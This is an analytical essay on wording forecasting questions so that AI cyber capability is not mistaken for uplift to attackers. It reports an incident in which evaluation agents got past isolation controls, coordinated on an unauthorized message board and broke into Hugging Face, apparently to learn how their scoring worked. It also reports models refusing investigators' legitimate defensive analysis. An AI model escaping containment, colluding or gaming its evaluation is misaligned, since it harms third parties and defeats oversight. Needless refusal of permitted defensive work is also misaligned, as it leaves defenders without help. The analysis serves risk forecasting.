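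A lack of known AI attacks is also weak evidence. The cyber insurer Resilience had no losses in the first half of 2026 from what it calls AI-specific attacks, such as manipulating a company's AI system or misusing its agents (*AI is reshaping cyber risk*, 2026). But that category excludes ordinary fraud carried out with an AI-written email. Phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud grew from 17.7% of the insurer's losses in the first half of 2024 to 85.3% two years later, and Resilience thinks AI is making old attacks more convincing. That growth doesn't prove AI is helping attackers, because a share can rise when other losses fall. Suppose the insurer had a 20% chance of recording an AI-specific loss if attackers are gaining, and a 5% chance if they aren't. Seeing none would lower a 30% estimate that attackers are gaining only to about 27%.

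An estimate of harm also has to include what defenders gain from AI. Suppose AI raises a state's chance of a successful attack from 30% to 36% while defences stay the same. If defenders then use AI to remove enough flaws, those figures might fall to 18% without the state's AI and 25% with it. The state's uplift would grow from six points to seven, but its attacks would succeed less often than before either side had AI. A forecast of harm should therefore compare 25% with the original 30%, rather than with the 18% used to measure uplift.

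The bugs defenders find could also add to the harm if they are fixed too slowly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, raises the same risk. SaferAI's models leave it out by holding defences constant. The worm survey covered it by comparing immediate open-weight release with a four-month head start for vetted defenders. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the head start would reduce the risk, but they disagreed widely about how much, and several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

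## Wording forecasting questions so that capability is not counted as uplift

Forecasters often publish their estimates as answers to questions with a closing date. On that date, someone resolves the question, usually as yes or no, by comparing its wording with what happened. The resolver has to follow the text even if its writer meant something else. A badly worded question about help to attackers can therefore resolve yes because a lab tested its own model, and people may then cite the answer as evidence of uplift.

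### Six ways a question goes wrong

The question "Will AI carry out a complete cyberattack without expert help by the end of 2027?" doesn't name an attacker. RAND's re-test would have resolved it yes, because an agent solved every challenge from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, but it did so on practice machines with no criminal involved. The Frontier Model Forum tells companies writing threat scenarios to specify the attacker, technique, stage of the attack and impact, and a forecasting question needs the same details. A better version is "By the end of 2027, will police or incident responders identify at least ten criminals with no security training who broke into companies by having an AI agent do the technical work?"

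A question can also count finding a flaw as an attack. "Will AI find a zero-day in a major browser in 2026?" resolved yes because of a lab test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was testing its model Astra on known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, when the model found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI is disclosing both to the maintainers. Changing "find" to "exploit" doesn't solve the problem, because researchers also build exploits in labs. A writer at the security company Radware gave an agent a short public description of a flaw in Fastjson, a Java library, and had an exploit working in an isolated lab within a couple of hours. A better question is "Will an attacker break into a system, without its owner's consent, using a zero-day that the attacker's own AI found?"

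The question "Will at least half of a group of novices complete a realistic attack with the best AI model?" doesn't measure uplift because it has no baseline. Half of them might have succeeded with a search engine and ready-made scripts. A better question is whether the success rate of novices with the model will be at least ten percentage points higher than that of similar novices who have the same resources except for that model.

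The date of the baseline matters too. A new model can show a large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over a model that anyone can already download, so a question about the new model needs the downloadable model as its baseline.

A question about whether a model is publicly available can mislead when the company sells the model but restricts some of its abilities. One example is "Will a model that can build zero-day exploits for well-protected systems be publicly available by October 2026?" In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra and said that it had this ability. But the published test results came from a version for approved defenders, and OpenAI at first planned to let only a small group of testers do advanced security work with the model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests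 for forbidden cyber help. Attackers could therefore buy the model but couldn't freely use it to build such exploits. A better question is whether a version that anyone can download, or buy without vetting, can build them with its safeguards as sold.

Counts of published vulnerabilities rise when defenders search harder. "Will 2026 set a record for published vulnerabilities?" would resolve yes even if no attacker had ever used AI. According to Radware, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and each fix left attackers one fewer bug to exploit. Counting only exploited flaws is better, but that count was already rising. Radware also cites a count by the security firm Rapid7 in which exploited flaws of high or critical severity rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. A question about whether the count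 would double could therefore have resolved yes without Mythos Preview. Asking what share of published flaws were exploited has the opposite problem, because extra disclosures lower the share. The solution is to ask whether exploited flaws rose faster in products that attackers' AI can attack than in a comparison group.

Finally, the question "Will an AI-enabled attack hit a government in 2027?" is too broad. It would count a gang that breaks in with a stolen password and then uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in its ransom note. Security companies use the label almost as loosely. Google applies "AI-enabled malware" to two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in which the AI's contribution was decoy code. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like harmless software. That may help it avoid detection, but most readers would imagine something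 very different. To fix the question, its writer would need to specify which job the AI must have done (finding the flaw, writing the exploit or choosing the commands) and what evidence of this the resolver will accept.

### Thresholds in the labs' safety frameworks

Question writers can use an AI company's threshold instead of inventing one, as in "Will OpenAI rate a model Critical for cybersecurity?" Whether that question is about uplift depends on how the company defines Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the levels at which the company requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU law. The table compares both frameworks' cyber thresholds with Google's, and adds one of OpenAI's biology and chemistry thresholds for contrast.

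| Threshold | What a model has to do to cross it | Attacker named | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None | None |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Build zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | None | None |
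| OpenAI, Tier 2 (cyber, legal document) | Give substantial uplift by removing the bottlenecks listed under High | Small organisations | None |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | None | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Give meaningful help towards creating known threats | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

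OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds measure what a model can do, but its biology threshold measures uplift. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can attack a test machine by itself, whereas making a pathogen still takes a person in a laboratory. OpenAI does apply a baseline to cyber risk earlier, when it decides which types of risk to track. It tracks a type only if existing tools couldn't produce the same harm without frontier AI.

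The Tier 2 wording comes closer to describing uplift, since it specifies that small organisations benefit. But it defines the uplift as removing bottlenecks, including by automating attacks, so a model could apparently cross the threshold by passing automation tests even if no small organisation had tried the model.

Google words its threshold as uplift and gives a baseline, but it doesn't say how much uplift is "sufficient" or who receives it. Its equivalent threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons specifies attackers with low to medium resources. Google's evidence is also mostly about capability, because it relies on "early warning evaluations" that test the model, together with expert judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability, which is a drawback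 in a source used to settle a forecast.

OpenAI's rating of Astra shows how much the details of resolution can matter. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra was Critical. The answer to a question that closed on 31 August would have depended on whether a precautionary rating counts. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, so this problem is likely to recur.

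The threshold may change before a question closes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still includes tests for Critical cyber capabilities. A question writer should copy the threshold's text and date into the question, and say what happens to the question if OpenAI replaces the threshold.

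### Two questions that researchers have asked

SaferAI's typical question to its experts avoids most of the faults above, because it names the attacker, the target, the step of the attack and the model's ability. But the experts' answers can't be checked against later events, because nobody records how often such attackers attempt that step and fail. The question is therefore useful for building a risk model, but not for finding out which experts forecast well.

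The condition in Halstead and Righetti's worm survey is about uplift to moderately skilled hackers, and conditions like that are rare and valuable. But it is almost impossible to check, because someone would have to recruit a sample of hackers and wait three months to see what they could build. A resolvable version of the question would need a condition that a public evaluator already measures.

### Five questions for five quantities

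The draft questions below treat capability, access, uplift, use and recorded exploitation as separate quantities. The thresholds are suggestions, and a forecaster could change them without restructuring the questions.

For capability at the frontier:

> By 31 December 2027, will the UK's AISI or the US government's CAISI report that an AI model broke out of the current release of a major web browser in at least five of ten attempts? Each attempt starts from scratch with no known flaw and uses at most $10,000 of computing. An attempt succeeds if the model runs commands on the computer outside the browser's sandbox. The institute's staff act as the attacker and give no help after the first instructions. Any model counts, released or not, with safeguards off. If neither institute publishes such a test, a developer's report counts if the browser's maker confirms the flaws. Otherwise the answer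 is no.

The draft question requires reliability at a fixed price because a single success has already been reported. OpenAI reported that Astra had built a complete exploit chain against a well-protected browser by September 2026. The draft also avoids a fixed benchmark, since those go out of date. The leading US models scored 76% on ExploitBench in the July comparison, and Astra scored 100% within about six weeks. OpenAI was concerned that the test material had contaminated the result, so it built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. A yes to this question would not show whether an attacker could get the model.

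For the access lag:

> Will AISI's last comparison of open-weight and closed models published in 2027 show the best open-weight model less than five months behind on simulated network attacks? The attacker is anyone who can download the model and rent machines to run it. The lag runs from the release of the first closed model that completed at least as many steps on average to the publication of the open-weight model's weights. Release to approved partners counts as release. Both models get the same number of tokens, and AISI switches off the closed model's safeguards. If AISI publishes no comparison, we use CAISI's latest comparison from 2027. If CAISI has none either, the question is void.

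The wording "the first closed model" matters because an open-weight model can easily beat a recent but weak closed one, which would make the lag look short. The fallback source has to run a similar test, because a change of source could have changed the answer for GLM-5.3: of Anthropic's and Epoch AI's figures, one was under five months and the other was over. The question doesn't cover the time attackers need to build a working setup, or attackers who may have no lag at all because they deceive a company or steal an account.

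For uplift in a controlled trial:

> Will the first qualifying randomised trial published between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 find that a newer AI agent helps novices attack a defended practice network? The trial needs at least 150 people with no security training or paid security work. Half get an agent that anyone can download or buy without vetting, with its safeguards unchanged. The other half get the same machines, scripts and internet access, plus the best agent that was public a year earlier. The answer is yes if the first group completes the whole attack at least ten percentage points more often and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. A government institute, university or research nonprofit must publish the results, and the question is void if no qualifying trial is published in that period.

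This measures what a year of progress adds. A third group with no AI would measure what AI adds in total.

A trial with too few novices can easily miss a real effect. If the true success rates were 20% and 40%, a trial with 40 novices in each group would get a statistically significant result only about half the time, compared with nearly 80% of the time with 75 in each group. The ten-point threshold is deliberately below the 20-point effect in this example. If the question required an estimate of at least 20 points and the true effect were exactly 20, the question would resolve "no" about half the time, however large the trial.

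The draft question counts completed attacks because speed is easy to misread. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison also includes only those who finished, and AI may have changed which novices did. Even a good trial can't reproduce a criminal's motives or fear of arrest, and no state service will volunteer its staff for one, so the question covers only low-skill attackers.

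For confirmed use by attackers:

> During 2027, will a state service or organised criminal group break into a system, without its owner's consent, using a zero-day that the attacker's own AI found? Any model counts, including a stolen or open-weight one. The break-in must happen before a fix is public. CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI must publish a report by 30 June 2028 that cites prompts, agent logs or the attacker's files as evidence that AI found the flaw. The style of the code is not enough. If reports conflict, a three-person panel named when the question opens will decide. If there is no qualifying report, the answer is no.

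One confirmed case is enough for the draft question to resolve yes, so it asks only whether such attacks happen at all. It has no baseline, so a yes wouldn't show that the group needed AI. The draft also requires a break-in, because attackers do a lot with AI that never reaches a victim. For example, Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, which shows interest and effort but not a successful attack.

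The strict evidence rule can miss real cases. Suppose five such break-ins happen in 2027 and each has a one in ten chance of leaving logs that an investigator recovers and publishes. The chance that none of them does is 59%, so the question would probably resolve no despite the five break-ins. Accepting code style as evidence would catch more real cases, but it would also count exploits for flaws that a person had found. For low-skill attackers, the draft question should cover n-days and count an exploit that AI wrote. The attacker who used Claude and Codex against 14 companies came close to that in 2026.

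For exploited vulnerabilities against a comparison group:

> Will exploited vulnerabilities rise at least twice as fast in products that an open-weight model can attack as in products that it can't? Before the question opens, a named evaluator tests GLM-5.3 on 200 widely used products and sorts them by whether it can turn a recent patch into a working exploit within 48 hours. Each group's ratio is the number of flaws published in January–June 2027 that attackers of any kind exploited within 90 days, divided by the same count for January–June 2026. The answer is yes if the ratio for products the model can attack is at least twice the ratio for the others. The counts come from the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues as they stand on 31 December 2027, and exclude flaws whose only recorded use was by an AI developer's own test agents. If either group has fewer than 30 exploited flaws in the 2026 period,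 the question is void.

GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August 2026, so the earlier period falls before attackers could download it. If each of the four counts had an expected value of about 30, chance alone would produce a "twice as fast" result roughly 3% of the time. Lowering the threshold to one and a half times as fast would raise that to about 13%.

This is still a rough test. Defenders may also find more flaws in the products that models can attack, which would give attackers more n-days in those products even if the attackers used no AI. Like Mosk's study, the draft cannot detect help that reaches both groups equally, and it counts each flaw only once.

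### Linking capability to harm with a conditional pair

To find out whether open-weight releases lead to attacks, a forecaster can use two questions that differ only in their condition. The first is "If a developer publishes the weights of a model that matches Claude Mythos 5.2 on AISI's network tests by 30 April 2027, will at least five companies confirm, between July 2027 and June 2028, break-ins in which an AI agent running on an open-weight model wrote the exploit?" The second begins "If no developer publishes the weights of such a model by 30 April 2027" and is otherwise identical. AISI has until 30 June 2027 to report its test results. The April date falls within the four to seven months that the access lag would suggest, so either condition could be met.

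Suppose a forecaster answers 45% if a match appears and 30% if it doesn't. The 15-point gap shows how strongly that forecaster connects the release to attacks. If the forecaster also thinks a match is 60% likely, the overall probability is 39% (0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 30%). Someone else could reach 39% by answering 39% to both, which would mean they see no connection between the release and attacks. Both would answer 39% to a single unconditional question, so it couldn't distinguish them.

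The 15-point gap isn't necessarily the effect of the release. If open-weight developers catch up by April, closed models may also be improving quickly, and more criminals may have learned to run agents. Only one of the two questions will resolve and the other will be void, so nobody can tell from a single pair whether the 15 points were right. Pairs for successive models would be more informative, although the same attackers and general progress would influence all of them.

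### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. OpenAI had reduced safeguards for an internal cybersecurity evaluation to see everything its models could do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

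According to Radware's reconstruction, the agents' test environment could reach the network only through a proxy server for downloading software packages. The agents found a zero-day in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research environment and reached the open internet. They guessed that Hugging Face probably hosted the answers to the benchmark. One flaw in the way the company processed datasets let them read its files, and another let them run code on a production machine. From there they collected passwords and keys, took control of a cluster of machines, and got into an internal database. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

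METR, an independent evaluator, describes the motive slightly differently in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 joined the attack, which they seemed to do mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

The intrusion into Hugging Face was real. The company hadn't consented, and nobody had disclosed the flaws used. The question "Will an AI autonomously hack a real company in 2026?" would therefore correctly resolve yes. But a question about uplift should not resolve yes on this case, because uplift is a gain to an attacker and there was no attacker here. The intrusion was a lab accident. OpenAI's staff weren't trying to get into Hugging Face, so their chance of doing so without AI can't serve as a baseline for measuring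 uplift.

The case is still better evidence about attackers than most benchmarks. The target was a live company with its own defences, and the agents handled every stage from finding a flaw to moving through the network. The case should raise a forecaster's estimate of what a well-resourced attacker could do with an equivalent model, no safeguards and the computing power to run hundreds of agents. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so an ordinary customer probably couldn't have repeated it.

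Safeguards also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. Its investigators first tried Claude models, which refused much of the work because requests to analyse the exploit looked like requests to launch it, so the investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. A question about how AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders would have to count such refusals too.

Intrusions like this depend on models' behavior as well as their capability. OpenAI afterwards built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra, which is far better at hacking, never did. Such accidental intrusions could therefore become less common as capability rises, which is a good reason to give them their own question: "During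 2027, will an AI developer or a victim confirm that AI agents entered a third party's systems although nobody had directed them to attack anyone?" If a criminal's agent strays from one victim to another, that belongs under attacker use, because the criminal intended to break in.

### The drafts against six events

The table applies the five draft questions to events from 2026, as if each question had been open all year with its dates changed to fit. The capability question has a lower threshold here, requiring only one unaided break-in, real or simulated, through a new flaw in any widely used product.

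| Event | Capability | Access lag | Trial | Attacker use | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announcement | Yes, from the FreeBSD exploit | Starts the clock | No effect | No, defenders ran the search | No effect by itself |
| FortiGate break-ins | No, no new flaw | No effect | No effect | No, no zero-day | Adds nothing, despite over 600 firewalls |
| Criminals' AI-made zero-day | No, people took part | No effect | No effect | No, nobody confirmed a break-in | Adds nothing without confirmed use |
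| PHP flaws | No, people ran the audits | No effect | No effect | No, the AI that found them wasn't the attackers' | Adds two, with or without AI |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | No effect, the model was unreleased | No effect | No, no state or criminal group | Adds nothing, by the exclusion for test agents |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | No, no working attack published | No effect, the models are unreleased | No effect | No | Adds nothing |

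The question "Will AI cause a major cybersecurity event in 2026?" could have resolved yes on any of the six. The drafts give two yes resolutions, both for capability, and neither involves an attacker.

The draft questions exclude some cases that a forecaster may want to count. The FortiGate attacker is one of the clearest known cases of AI helping somebody with little skill, but it gets a "no" on all five drafts because the attacker got in with reused passwords. A forecaster who cares about low-skill attackers should add a question about break-ins of any kind in which recovered logs show an agent doing the technical work. The criminals' zero-day also gets a "no", partly because Google's discovery may have stopped the attack. A question about attempted attacks would include it if the resolution rules accepted features of the code as evidence.

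The PHP flaws show why the attacker-use draft needs the words "the group's own AI". Researchers used AI to find or rediscover those flaws, but the attacks came from other people. Under the looser phrase "a zero-day found by AI", one confirmed break-in before the patch would have resolved the question yes, even if the attacker had never used a model.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms, withholds the methods and says the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use.

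This is remarkable evidence of capability, but it is hard to fit into a question. A weakness in an algorithm may affect thousands of programs without being a bug in any of them, so the word "vulnerability" may not cover it. A resolver can't judge its severity while the details are secret, so question writers should say whether a government agency's confirmation is enough when the agency publishes no details. The announcement gave attackers no method to copy, but it did reveal that there is a weakness to look for. Two labs also succeeded separately, which suggests that a third group with a similar model might too.

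### What precision costs

A precise question about uplift may take years to resolve, or be voided because nobody paid for the trial, whereas a loose question usually resolves on time because some event will satisfy it. Aguirre and colleagues published on 28 May 2026, roughly eight or nine months after their fieldwork began, which is longer than AISI's estimate of the access lag. By the time such a trial is published, anyone may be able to download a model better than the ones it tested. Within weeks, RAND's own re-test with newer agents had overturned much of the earlier result.

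A void question also wastes the work that people put into it. If the chance that somebody publishes a qualifying trial is one in four, there is a three in four chance that the forecasts will never be scored, and good forecasters may not bother. It helps to ask separately, "Will anyone publish a qualifying trial by the deadline?" Funders could then see how likely the gap in evidence is to remain, and forecasters could decide how much effort to put into the main question.

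Relaxing the trial's conditions would make an answer more likely, but some conditions are safer to relax than others. A trial with 100 novices instead of 150 would give a noisier result, and one on a practice network without defenders would be less realistic, but both would still measure uplift. A trial without a control group would measure only capability. If no trial is likely, the honest substitute is to ask the capability and access-lag questions, labeled as such, and estimate uplift separately with the assumptions written down.

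Aguirre and colleagues recommend steps that would make precise questions easier to answer. They want researchers to standardise uplift benchmarks for offensive cyber operations, and regulators to require AI developers to report the potential uplift from their models. They also propose a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which could be a better source for the attacker-use question than whatever companies choose to publish. If a developer had to run a small controlled trial before each major release, the trial question could be answered several times a year. But an outside body would still need to check the results, because the developer would be assessing its own model.
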